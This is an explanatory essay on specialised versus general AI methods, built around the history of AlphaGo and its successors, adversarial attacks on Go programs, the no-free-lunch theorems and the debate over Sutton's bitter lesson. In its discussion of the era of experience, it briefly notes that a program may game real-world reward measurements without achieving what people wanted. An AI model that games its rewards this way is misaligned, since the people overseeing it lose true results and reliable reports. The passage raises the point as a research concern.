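# Specialised and general AI systems: whether to make a system such as AlphaGo more robust or to look for general principles

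## What the choice is, and how Go programs work

A specialised (or domain-specific) AI system is designed or trained for a single task or field, such as the board game Go or the prediction of protein shapes. Researchers can spend years perfecting such a system, or they can look for methods and principles that work across many fields and use individual programs mostly to test ideas. The two kinds of work compete for the same people and compute (the calculation needed to train or run a system). They are also associated with different expectations about how fast AI will improve and how far people can rely on it.

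Go is the best-documented case. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat one of the strongest players in the world. Its successors became even stronger after their developers removed most of the human knowledge of Go built into the program. From 2022, researchers beat programs of the same family with strategies that lose to amateurs. One response is to fix the programs. Another is to ask why such strong programs had this weakness, and whether systems outside Go share it.

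The underlying disagreement is older than AlphaGo. As Yudkowsky remembers their debate about how quickly AI might advance, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that a system's basic design mattered much compared with accumulated domain knowledge, the facts and strategies about a task that people build into it. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that the Go results favoured design over knowledge. He also wrote that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI". Both statements can be true because "general" has more than one meaning.

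### Three meanings of "general"

A general method is a learning or search procedure that developers can apply to many domains with little change. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, is a clear example. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used the same algorithm, network design and settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). They changed only the encoding of each game's board and moves and the amount of random noise that makes the program try unusual moves, which they scaled to the number of legal moves in each game. But they trained a separate copy for each game. The chess copy takes in a chessboard and puts out chess moves, so it cannot play Go. AlphaZero's method is therefore general, but each trained copy is narrow. The method's generality is also limited, since all three are two-player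 games with exact rules and nothing hidden from either side.

A general model is a single trained system that performs many tasks. The main examples today are large language models, which are neural networks (layers of adjustable numbers). Developers train them to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text, then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Because people can describe so many tasks in words, the same model can translate a letter, write a program and discuss a Go position. Some models, such as Google's Gemini, also handle pictures and sound.

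A general principle is a claim about why systems succeed or fail, and it need not come with a program. One example comes from self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself. An idealised form of self-play provably arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. If this were also true of real programs, a strong player trained by self-play should be hard to exploit, in Go or in any similar contest. Such a principle can turn out to be false, and discovering that is useful for work on many other systems.

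Writers easily switch between these meanings. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on programs that learn to play games, describes the field's history as a move from narrow intelligence "towards somewhat more general intelligence". The method became more general over that history, but each finished Go or chess program still played its own game. The success of a general method is only weak evidence that one model can do everything, and no evidence that the resulting systems are reliable.

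### Average-case and worst-case performance

A program that is reliable in ordinary games can be unreliable against an opponent who exploits its weaknesses. Suppose that program A loses every game in which one rare pattern of stones appears and wins all the others. The pattern turns up in one ordinary game in 1,000, so A wins 99.9% of ordinary games and looks much better than program B, which wins 95% of its games whatever its opponent tries. Against an opponent who has learned how to produce the pattern every time, A loses every game and B still wins 95%.

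If *w(x)* is a program's win rate in situation *x* and *p(x)* is how often that situation comes up, average-case performance is the sum of *p(x)w(x)* over all situations, and worst-case performance is the smallest value of *w(x)*. An opponent looking for weaknesses changes *p* without changing *w*. Ordinary testing protects poorly against this. In a test of 1,000 ordinary games, there is a 37% chance that A's fatal pattern never appears, and repairing the fault would raise A's average win rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

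Robustness means good worst-case performance. Nobody can compute it exactly for Go, which has about 10^172 possible states, so researchers estimate an upper bound by training a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of the program under test, the victim. A successful adversary proves that the victim is at least that weak, but a failed attempt proves little, since a better search might have found a winning strategy. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) uses three working standards. A robust program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, and training an adversary that beats it should take a lot of compute. More speculatively, the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses by calculating longer before it moves.

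In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to test whether improving a system's average-case performance also improves its worst case. If it does, making systems more capable will make them robust without special effort. Go looked like a favourable case because the programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and every training game was against an opponent trying to win.

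### The rules of Go that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A stone never moves once it is down. The empty points next to it along the lines are its liberties, and touching stones of one colour form a group that shares its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. The game ends when both players pass. Whoever controls more of the board wins, and the players compete mostly for territory, the empty points that one side has surrounded.

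A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even with perfect play. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty spaces, called eyes. To capture such a group, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but can fill neither because a stone played into either one would have no liberties. A group is dead if it cannot make two eyes, escape or capture its attackers. Its stones may stay on the board for the rest of the game, because good players see no need to use moves removing them. Deciding which groups are alive can take a long calculation, and a player who misjudges a large group usually loses the game. The later defeats of Go programs were largely due to mistakes of this sort.

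When two players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with several handicap stones on the board. The number of stones roughly measures the gap between them.

### How AlphaGo worked in 2016

The methods that had worked for chess worked poorly for Go. A Go player has around 250 legal moves per turn, against about 35 in chess, and games last longer. Judging a position was the greater obstacle. A chess program can get a fair first estimate by counting the pieces, but nobody had found a quick, reasonable way to calculate who is ahead in Go. For years, Go programs had played no better than strong amateurs.

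DeepMind built a program that learned the judgement from examples. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, describe two kinds of neural network. A policy network suggests moves, so the program only has to consider a few of the 250. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program doesn't have to play every line out to the end.

The developers first trained a policy network to imitate strong human players. It learned from 30 million moves in their games until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time, compared with a previous record of 44%. For each point on the board, the network received 48 numbers, which covered the positions of the stones and also details such as how many stones a move there would capture.

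The next stage was self-play, in which a copy of the imitating network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. Varying the opponents kept the network from learning to beat only its latest version. The improved network beat the imitating one in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 continuations before every move.

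DeepMind trained the value network on 30 million positions from the self-play games, each from a different game. The training reduced (*v* − *z*)², where *v* is the network's estimate and *z* is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share a result, so a network trained on many positions from each game may memorise the games instead of learning to judge positions.

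AlphaGo also judged positions using rollouts, which are fast simulated games played from a position to the end. A simple move-picker chose the moves for both sides. It chose the same move as human experts only 24% of the time, but it took 2 millionths of a second per move, while the policy network took 3 thousandths of a second.

During a real game, Monte Carlo tree search brought these parts together. The search builds a branching record of possible continuations, and adds to it in repeated passes:

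1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree. It prefers moves that have led to good results so far, and moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has seldom tried.
2. At the edge of the tree it adds a new position.
3. It scores that position as (1 − λ)*v* + λ*r*, where *v* is the value network's estimate and *r* is the result of a rollout. DeepMind got the strongest play with λ = 0.5, an equal mix.
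4. It passes the score back up the line and updates the average for every move along the way.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move its search has visited most. Researchers measure how much a program searches in visits, the number of passes the search makes before each move. With one visit, the program plays the move its policy network suggests. Tseng and colleagues put the superhuman threshold for the Go program in their experiments at 64 visits, and tested it with up to 65,536.

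The imitating network worked better for suggesting moves inside the search than the self-play network, even though the self-play network was stronger on its own. The developers guessed that self-play had tuned the stronger network to answer the best replies, and that the human-like one covered a wider range of moves.

Silver and Hassabis called the methods general purpose and hoped to extend them to climate modelling and the analysis of disease. The learning procedures are general purpose, but the system as a whole still relied on knowledge of Go. The university course notes *Deep Learning & Tree Search* list its need for records of expert human games and for a rollout policy handcrafted for Go as limitations.

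KataGo, the open-source program that Wang, Tseng and their colleagues attacked, has a simpler core. It uses one network with two outputs, a policy head and a value head, and it uses tree search in training as well as in play. The program runs a search for each self-play move. Training then adjusts the policy head towards the moves the search favoured and the value head towards the game's final result. Better outputs improve the search, which then provides better training targets for the next round.

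### The match against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo first played other programs. It won 499 of 500 games on a single machine, and according to Silver and Hassabis, it won even after giving its opponents four free moves at the start. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5 games to 0. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap.

Lee Sedol, who had won more international titles than all but one player in history, was a much harder opponent. AlphaGo beat him by four games to one in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. Plaat recalls that specialists in computer games had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

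Lee's one win came in the fourth game. AlphaGo was ahead until Lee's 78th move, which its policy network had not rated as likely. AlphaGo had therefore searched that move very little, and it misplayed the position and lost. That June, Aja Huang, a member of the team, told an audience in the Netherlands that DeepMind had repaired the weakness and that AlphaGo would now keep its lead after the same move.

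Five games against one player are good evidence of strength in ordinary top-level play. They could not have shown much about the program's worst case, because Lee had only a few days to look for a weakness and no copy of the program to practise on. He found one anyway, which suggests that weaknesses were not very hard to find.

### The strategies under comparison

Huang's repair is an example of the most direct strategy, which is to find a fault in one system and fix it. KataGo's developer has done the same on a larger scale. Since December 2022, a small share of the program's self-play games, at first 0.08%, has started from hand-written positions based on a known attack. This takes few resources and teaches the program about known faults, but it relies on somebody finding each fault and on the program generalising beyond the examples.

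A more ambitious strategy is to look for a training method that produces robustness in general. Tseng and colleagues tried repeated rounds of adversarial training. In each round, an adversary looks for a new attack and the victim then learns to withstand it. The procedure needs no hand-picked positions or knowledge of Go, so if it worked, it could carry over to other domains. They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one to test whether the network's design caused the vulnerability.

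Other researchers would leave Go alone and build broader models. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, takes this view of science. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that DeepMind's scientific systems are impressive but highly specialised, and that breakthroughs such as limitless clean energy will need general systems that can find connections between subjects. This is a prediction by someone whose company is building such systems, and the essay does not test it against the alternative.

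Hassabis would still keep the specialised systems, and the last strategy is to let a general model use them as tools. A model that needed the structure of a protein could use AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, instead of working it out itself. The general model then does not have to match every specialised system, and work on those systems remains useful. But the combination also inherits their hidden faults, unless the general model can detect when an answer they return is wrong.

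## What theory says about specialised and general methods

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out a method that is good at everything. They state that every method does equally well on average over all possible problems, so a method that beats another on some problems must do worse than it on average over the rest. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved this for learning from examples. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved similar results for search, in which a program looks for the best of many options.

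The smallest example has two questions, A and B, each with the answer yes or no, which makes four possible problems. A learner sees the answer to A and has to predict the answer to B. Only four rules for doing this exist:

| Answer to A | Answer to B | Rule: same as A | Rule: opposite of A | Rule: always yes | Rule: always no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | right | wrong | right | wrong |
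| yes | no | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| no | yes | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| no | no | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Every rule for guessing B from A is right on exactly two of the four problems, because whatever the learner sees for A, two problems are still possible, and they have opposite answers to B. Adding more questions doesn't help. With *n* yes-or-no questions there are 2^*n* possible problems, and picking one at random is the same as tossing a coin for every answer, so the answers a learner has already seen carry no information about the others.

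In the version for search, a problem *f* gives every option a cost. After an algorithm *a* has tried *m* different options, it has a list *d* of their costs. Wolpert and Macready proved that the sum of P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) over all problems *f* is the same for every algorithm. So an algorithm that moves towards lower costs finds low costs no more often, on average, than one that moves towards higher costs. Researchers often choose between learning methods by testing each on data they have held back. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that choosing the method that does worst on this test works just as well, over all possible problems, as choosing the one that does best.

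This gives narrow systems little support in practice, because the tasks people care about are not a random sample of all possible problems. A method's expected score is the sum of P(*f*)S(*a*, *f*) over all problems, where P(*f*) is the probability of meeting problem *f* and S(*a*, *f*) is the score of method *a* on it. Suppose that in the small example "yes, yes" and "no, no" each come up 45% of the time and the other two problems 5% each. The rule "same as A" is then right 90% of the time, and "opposite of A" 10%. In many real tasks, similar inputs tend to have similar answers. A method that uses this regularity can do well in many fields at once, and it does poorly mostly on problems whose answers look random, which nobody needs to solve.

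Wolpert warns that showing real problems are not uniformly random does not show which method to use on them, since a method does well only if it fits the problems it is used on. This is also true of specialised methods. The no-free-lunch theorems measure effort by the number of different options an algorithm tries, not by how long it calculates, so they cannot show which approach makes better use of growing compute.

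Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, nevertheless use the theorems to argue for specialisation. They conclude that no system can be good at every computable task, which is true but rules out little that anyone is trying to build. Their stronger argument is that a network with limited resources has to divide its capacity among the tasks it learns, and training on one can make it worse at another. They expect a program that predicts protein structures and also folds laundry to be worse than AlphaFold at predicting the structures. But they accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, so whether it helps or hurts, and by how much, has to be measured.

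Goldfeder and colleagues also distinguish domain knowledge from domain specialisation. As compute grows, developers may need to know less about proteins to build a good protein program, but the program still gains from training only on proteins. Someone can therefore reject built-in knowledge and still prefer specialised systems.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known case against built-in knowledge is a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and argued roughly as follows:

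1. The cost of compute falls exponentially, so massively more of it becomes available within slightly longer than a typical research project.
2. Building in knowledge always helps at first. Later the benefit levels off, and the added complexity can make it harder for a method to use more compute.
3. Search and learning keep improving as compute grows.
4. Researchers could pursue both approaches, but in practice time and commitment given to one are lost to the other.

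Sutton concluded that general methods outperform specialised ones by a large margin in the long run, and that researchers should build in only the procedures that let a system make its own discoveries.

The evidence for general methods is historical. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Go followed a similar pattern about 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, trained neural networks replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes.

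A list of well-known successes cannot show how often built-in knowledge kept its lead, and the chess example in Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" relied partly on such knowledge. Michael Nielsen, a self-described outsider who wrote notes on the essay, points out that Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second but judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton called the lesson an observation about one period of 70 years that need not hold for the next 70.

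Suppose expert knowledge lets a program reach a certain strength with a tenth of the compute. A program without that knowledge needs ten times as much compute, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings. If the compute available to researchers doubles every two years, the program without the knowledge reaches the same strength about 6.6 years later. If it doubles every six months, the delay is about 1.7 years. In general, if the knowledge reduces the compute needed by a factor of *s*, the delay is *T* log₂ *s* years, where *T* is the doubling time in years.

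A lead of 6.6 years is valuable to anyone who needs a working system soon. Nielsen objects that "ultimately" in Sutton's claim could mean 5 years or 100, and guesses, without evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. More importantly, the program with the knowledge can use the extra compute too. If it always needs a tenth of the compute, it stays 6.6 years ahead. For the general method to overtake it, that advantage has to shrink as compute grows and eventually become a disadvantage.

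### Whether the advantage shrinks as compute grows

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found such a case in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. Developers of language models usually discard most of the text they collect from the web and train on what looks best. The researchers took about 670 million tokens (words or parts of words) from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version, going over the same text many times.

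The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute and the best with the most compute. Models with 330 million or more parameters (adjustable numbers) eventually did better when trained on it than on any filtered version, but a model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of doing so. Large models even gained from extra web pages whose words the researchers had shuffled, presumably because words on the same subject still appeared together.

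For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on everything could overtake training on text selected by a standard filter at around 10^30 calculations. That is enough to train a model of roughly 700 trillion parameters on one pass over the text. The estimate is rough because it extends a trend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, but it implies that filtering remains worthwhile up to a very large amount of computation before it becomes harmful.

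*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a similar change in training language models to reason. A model with 104 billion parameters needed a hand-designed reward to learn to structure its answers and check them, while a model with one trillion parameters learned to do both without that reward. Two models are too few to show how quickly the need for such help disappears.

In other cases the advantage lasts. When a molecule rotates, the forces between its atoms rotate with it. Developers can build this symmetry into a network that predicts those forces, so that the network does not have to learn it. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised models, cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh in which networks with such built-in symmetries kept their advantage over networks without them as scale grew, and the two kinds improved at different rates.

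A difference in rates matters more than a fixed saving because its effect grows with compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general network's error falls in proportion to *C*^−0.10, where *C* is compute, and that the error of a network with the symmetry falls in proportion to *C*^−0.12. If both have the same error at *C* = 1, the general network needs *C*^1.2 units of compute to match what the other does with *C*. The saving is *C*^0.2, which is tenfold at *C* = 100,000 and a hundredfold at *C* = 10 billion. Sutton's essay named symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, so this result counts directly against that part of the essay.

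The difference probably arises because the symmetry is exactly true, so building it in excludes only wrong answers. A text filter is a rough guess about what is useful, so it discards good material along with the bad. Nielsen quotes the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende making a similar point, that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Go has exact rules as well as approximate human advice about good moves, and experiments with Go programs can measure how much each helps.

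### Whether compute and data keep growing

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. One of his six objections was that progress in chips was slowing. Some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for compute on a single chip was moving from one year to twenty. At that rate, a chip's compute would take 66 years to grow tenfold, so it would be very worthwhile to build in knowledge that cut the compute needed by the same factor.

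But researchers can also use more chips, design them for neural networks and spend more money. Nielsen expected the lesson to weaken gradually, but thought compute per unit of cost might still grow by a factor of a million over the next few decades. That is 20 doublings, or one every 18 months if the growth takes 30 years. At that rate, it would take about five years to match a tenfold saving in compute.

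Compute is also useless without something to learn from. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, and the rules determine who won each one. Facts about the world are harder to obtain. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) argues that the comparison with games therefore works poorly for language. A model can generate more example summaries, but it cannot invent the facts that belong in them. Part of what a language model has to learn is human knowledge, which people have to keep supplying.

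The data must also resemble the situations in which people will use the system. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that the bitter lesson holds only in stable conditions. It claims that when conditions shift, simple methods that contain expert knowledge do better than raw compute, because experts can reject coincidental patterns that held only in the training data. This is plausible for a small data set with a known flaw but doubtful as a general rule, since experts have mistaken beliefs too, and broader training data can make unfamiliar situations familiar.

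An opponent who searches for a program's weaknesses produces an extreme shift of this kind. The historical cases behind the bitter lesson mostly concern strength or accuracy under ordinary conditions, so Sutton could be right about them even if the winning systems were easy to exploit. A separate theory deals with exploitability in self-play, and the attacks on Go programs tested it.

### How much people still build in

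Brooks also argued that supposedly general methods depend on a lot of human work, and he called it "sleight of hand" to leave that work out of the account. The networks that transformed image recognition use convolution, which applies the same small detectors at every place in a picture. People designed this in because an object can appear anywhere in the frame, and learning it from examples would take far more compute. People also choose the network and the training procedure, and collect and label the data.

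Sutton's essay accepts convolution and some other invariances as part of modern vision systems, so he and Brooks disagree partly about which methods count as general. It also matters whether people can reuse the work on other tasks. Convolution helps with X-rays, street scenes and satellite pictures, while a rule about capturing groups helps only in Go. Brooks's complaint is stronger for labels, which are often as specific to a task as hand-written rules.

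Brooks argues that a solution should be judged by its total cost, including electricity and human ingenuity. He noted that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 for a human brain, and that only very large companies could afford to train some networks. Because of these costs, a specialised design can be the better choice for a small robot or a university laboratory, even if Sutton is right about the frontier of research.

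The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects on different grounds. He has long argued that learning systems need innate structure, such as built-in ways of representing objects, space and causes. Sutton's essay lists space and objects, along with symmetries, as things not to build in. In *Game over for pure LLMs*, Marcus calls the essay's central thesis overstated. The success of convolution supports him in part, because a little innate structure can save a great deal of learning. But it does not show that researchers know how to write down a useful theory of objects or causes. Sutton's examples from vision and speech are largely of people who tried something similar and were overtaken.

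Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, adds that evolution and human culture have already done an enormous amount of learning, which is lost when a system starts from nothing. When Patel asked why systems could not start from human knowledge and then learn from experience, Sutton agreed that this was not a bad idea in principle, but said that it had always turned out badly in practice. He guessed that people become too attached to the knowledge-based approach. AlphaGo fits this claim poorly, because it began by imitating human games and then beat Lee Sedol, although its successors did better without human games.

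### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a high test score shows that a system has a skill, but not how it acquired that skill. Developers can give a system a skill by building in the answers, or by training it on so many examples that little in the test is new. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, in a passage that Goldfeder and colleagues quote. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from that experience.

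Suppose two Go programs are equally strong and started with the same knowledge, but one needed 30 million games to learn and the other needed 30,000. By Chollet's measure the second is far more intelligent, and its learning method is probably the better choice for a new game in which experience is hard to get. If the second program had started with a library of expert strategies, its advantage might disappear, since the library would account for some of its skill.

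Chollet's distinction between skill and the efficiency of learning it is compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson, which concerns the methods that eventually perform best when compute is plentiful. A method can perform best and still learn very inefficiently. But the distinction does rule out treating superhuman Go as evidence of general ability. It also affects the choice of strategy. Someone who wants protein structures needs a skilled program and need not care how it got its skill, but someone who wants to know how a method will handle unfamiliar tasks has to measure how efficiently it learns them.

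Goldfeder and colleagues likewise propose judging systems by how quickly they learn new tasks, but they reject Chollet's use of human intelligence as the standard. They also object to calling people general at all, noting that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is weak at chess compared with a computer. They report that Hassabis replied by accusing their co-author LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argues that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these.

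### Whether language models are a case of the lesson

Many people who build large language models cite Sutton's essay in support of making them larger. Sutton told Patel that the models clearly use massive computation, but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relies on human knowledge and is overtaken by one that doesn't.

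Silver and Sutton (2025) make the argument at greater length in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which divides recent AI into periods. In the "era of simulation", programs such as AlphaZero learned from experience and discovered strategies that people had missed, but the approach did not carry over from closed problems with exact rewards to the open-ended real world. In the "era of human data", language models became much broader by learning from text, but lost much of the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect the coming "era of experience" to combine breadth with discovery.

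Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a system that checks proofs. For other fields, they suggest rewards that come from the world, such as students' exam results for a teaching program or the measured strength of a new material. Good measurements of this kind take longer and cost more than checking a proof, and a program may find ways to score better on them without achieving what people wanted.

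In this history, using less human knowledge did not always give better results. Removing human examples made Go programs stronger, but human examples gave one language model thousands of abilities that training without them had not produced. In his exchange with Sutton, Patel pointed out that MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, was a general framework for training specialised players. Sutton replied that its developers had not tried to make one player for all the games, and that the underlying idea was fully general. But he also said that current methods cannot reliably make what a system learns in one situation carry over well to others, and that researchers get this result by adjusting systems by hand.

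Sutton has called language models a "dead end" for superintelligence (The Tech, 2026). However, he thinks a system can make true discoveries if it generates possibilities, tests them and keeps what works, and his examples include AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming system Claude Code (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*). Claude Code is built on a language model that first learned from human text, so on Sutton's own account, starting this way does not prevent discovery when the system can run its code and see whether it works.

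## Experiments that removed Go knowledge from AlphaGo and put some back

Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind rebuilt AlphaGo three times, and each new program contained less knowledge of Go than the one before. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, AlphaZero ignored the symmetry of the Go board, and MuZero did not use the rules when it looked ahead. In Go, each was at least as strong as its predecessor. In 2019 David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, added some Go knowledge back in his program KataGo and measured how much compute it saved.

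Each time DeepMind's researchers changed how much Go knowledge the system had, they also changed the network, the training procedure or the amount of compute. The projects were therefore not controlled experiments, and these other changes explain part of the results.

### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

The original AlphaGo imitated human players before it began self-play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced a version that started from random moves and learned only from games against itself. They removed the hand-made features, so the network received only the current and recent positions of the stones. They also removed the rollouts, so the search relied entirely on the network to judge positions.

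Other changes did not involve human knowledge. A single network with two outputs replaced the separate policy and value networks. It was a residual network, in which each group of layers adds a correction to its input, making very deep networks easier to train. The program also used tree search during training, in the loop that KataGo later adopted.

AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours of training to overtake the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat the older program by 100 games to 0 under the time limits used in the match against Lee. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while the older program ran on 48.

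Removing human knowledge may have mattered less than the 100–0 score suggests. To measure the effect of the new network design, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games, with and without each of the two design changes. The residual design added over 600 points on the Elo scale, which measures strength from results, and combining the two networks added about 600 more. A player 200 points ahead wins about 75% of games, and one 1,200 points ahead wins about 99.9%. The new design alone could therefore account for nearly all of the 100–0 result.

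A better test of the value of the human games compared two networks of the same design, one trained to predict human experts' moves and the other trained by self-play. The imitating network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-play network beat it within 24 hours of training. This shows that self-play is better than imitation alone, but not that it is better than imitation followed by self-play, which is how the original AlphaGo learned.

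AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but added human data and features, so comparing the two comes closer to showing what human knowledge contributed. In January 2017, Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then beat Master by 89 games to 11. Human knowledge was therefore unnecessary for superhuman strength. It may also have held Master back, but one match cannot separate the effect of the human games from that of the features, or rule out the possibility that the two programs differed in how much they were trained.

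AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know about the game. After 3 hours of training it chased captures like a beginner, and after 19 hours it showed a grasp of territory and of which groups were alive. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that were previously unknown.

### AlphaZero: no Go symmetries

Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change who is winning, so every position has eight equivalent versions. AlphaGo Zero used this to get eight training examples from each position. During search, it also randomly rotated or reflected the board before the network evaluated it, which averaged out some of the network's errors. AlphaZero did neither, because this method does not work in chess or shogi, where pawns move only forward.

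DeepMind removed other adjustments too, including the automatic tuning of the search settings for Go. AlphaGo Zero had also tested each new network against the best earlier one, and replaced the earlier one only if the new network won more than 55% of the games. AlphaZero kept updating a single network without this test.

In the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero trained on Go for 34 hours, using 5,000 TPUs to generate games, and then beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in December 2018. They reported that after 13 days of training, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. They concluded that a general approach could match one that used symmetry to multiply its data by eight.

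AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go, over four times as many as its opponent, according to the preprint by Silver and colleagues. It searched half as much before each move, with 800 visits instead of 1,600, so it did roughly twice as much searching in total if the games were of similar length. Using symmetry therefore probably saved compute, but AlphaZero reached the same strength without it. The comparison left out the stronger version of AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for 40 days.

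### MuZero: no rules in the search

AlphaZero's search still depended on a perfect simulator of the game. For every move it considered, the simulator worked out the resulting position, listed the legal replies and checked whether the game was over. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all of this with a model that the program learned for itself. It has three parts:

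- *s*₀ = *h*(*o*) turns the observation *o*, such as the current board and recent positions, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- (*r*ₖ, *s*ₖ) = *g*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ) takes a hidden state and an imagined move *a*ₖ, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- (*p*ₖ, *v*ₖ) = *f*(*s*ₖ) suggests moves from a hidden state and estimates who will win.

MuZero applies *g* ten times to look ten moves ahead, without working out what the board would look like. Training compares the predictions made from the hidden states, up to five moves ahead, with the moves the search prefers, the rewards and the final result. It does not require the hidden states to match real positions.

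For each board game, MuZero used 1,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 to train the network. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with 16 residual blocks in its network instead of AlphaZero's 20. The learned model also stayed accurate in much longer searches than those used in training. With up to 10 seconds per move instead of about 0.1, MuZero still played as well as AlphaZero, which searched using the real rules.

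MuZero's method was more general than AlphaZero's, because the same algorithm also learned 57 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, with a separate copy trained for each game. It outscored R2D2, the previous best system, on 42 of them. R2D2 chose its actions without planning ahead, an approach that was far behind planning systems in chess and Go.

### What DeepMind still built in

The original AlphaGo relied on everything in this table, and its successors on less and less of it.

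| Given to the system | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | yes | no | no | no |
| Hand-made Go features | yes | no | no | no |
| Rollouts | yes | no | no | no |
| Rotations and reflections of the board | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rules of the game during search | yes | yes | yes | no |
| List of legal moves in the current position | yes | yes | yes | yes |
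| Software that runs and scores the training games | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Input arranged as a board | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Convolutional network | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monte Carlo tree search | yes | yes | yes | yes |

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, called this overstated. He described what a system can do as a function of its built-in algorithms, representations and knowledge, and its experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. People had chosen to give AlphaGo Zero tree search, convolution, the layout of the board and a perfect simulator. People who knew both games also decided to use symmetry in Go and drop it for chess.

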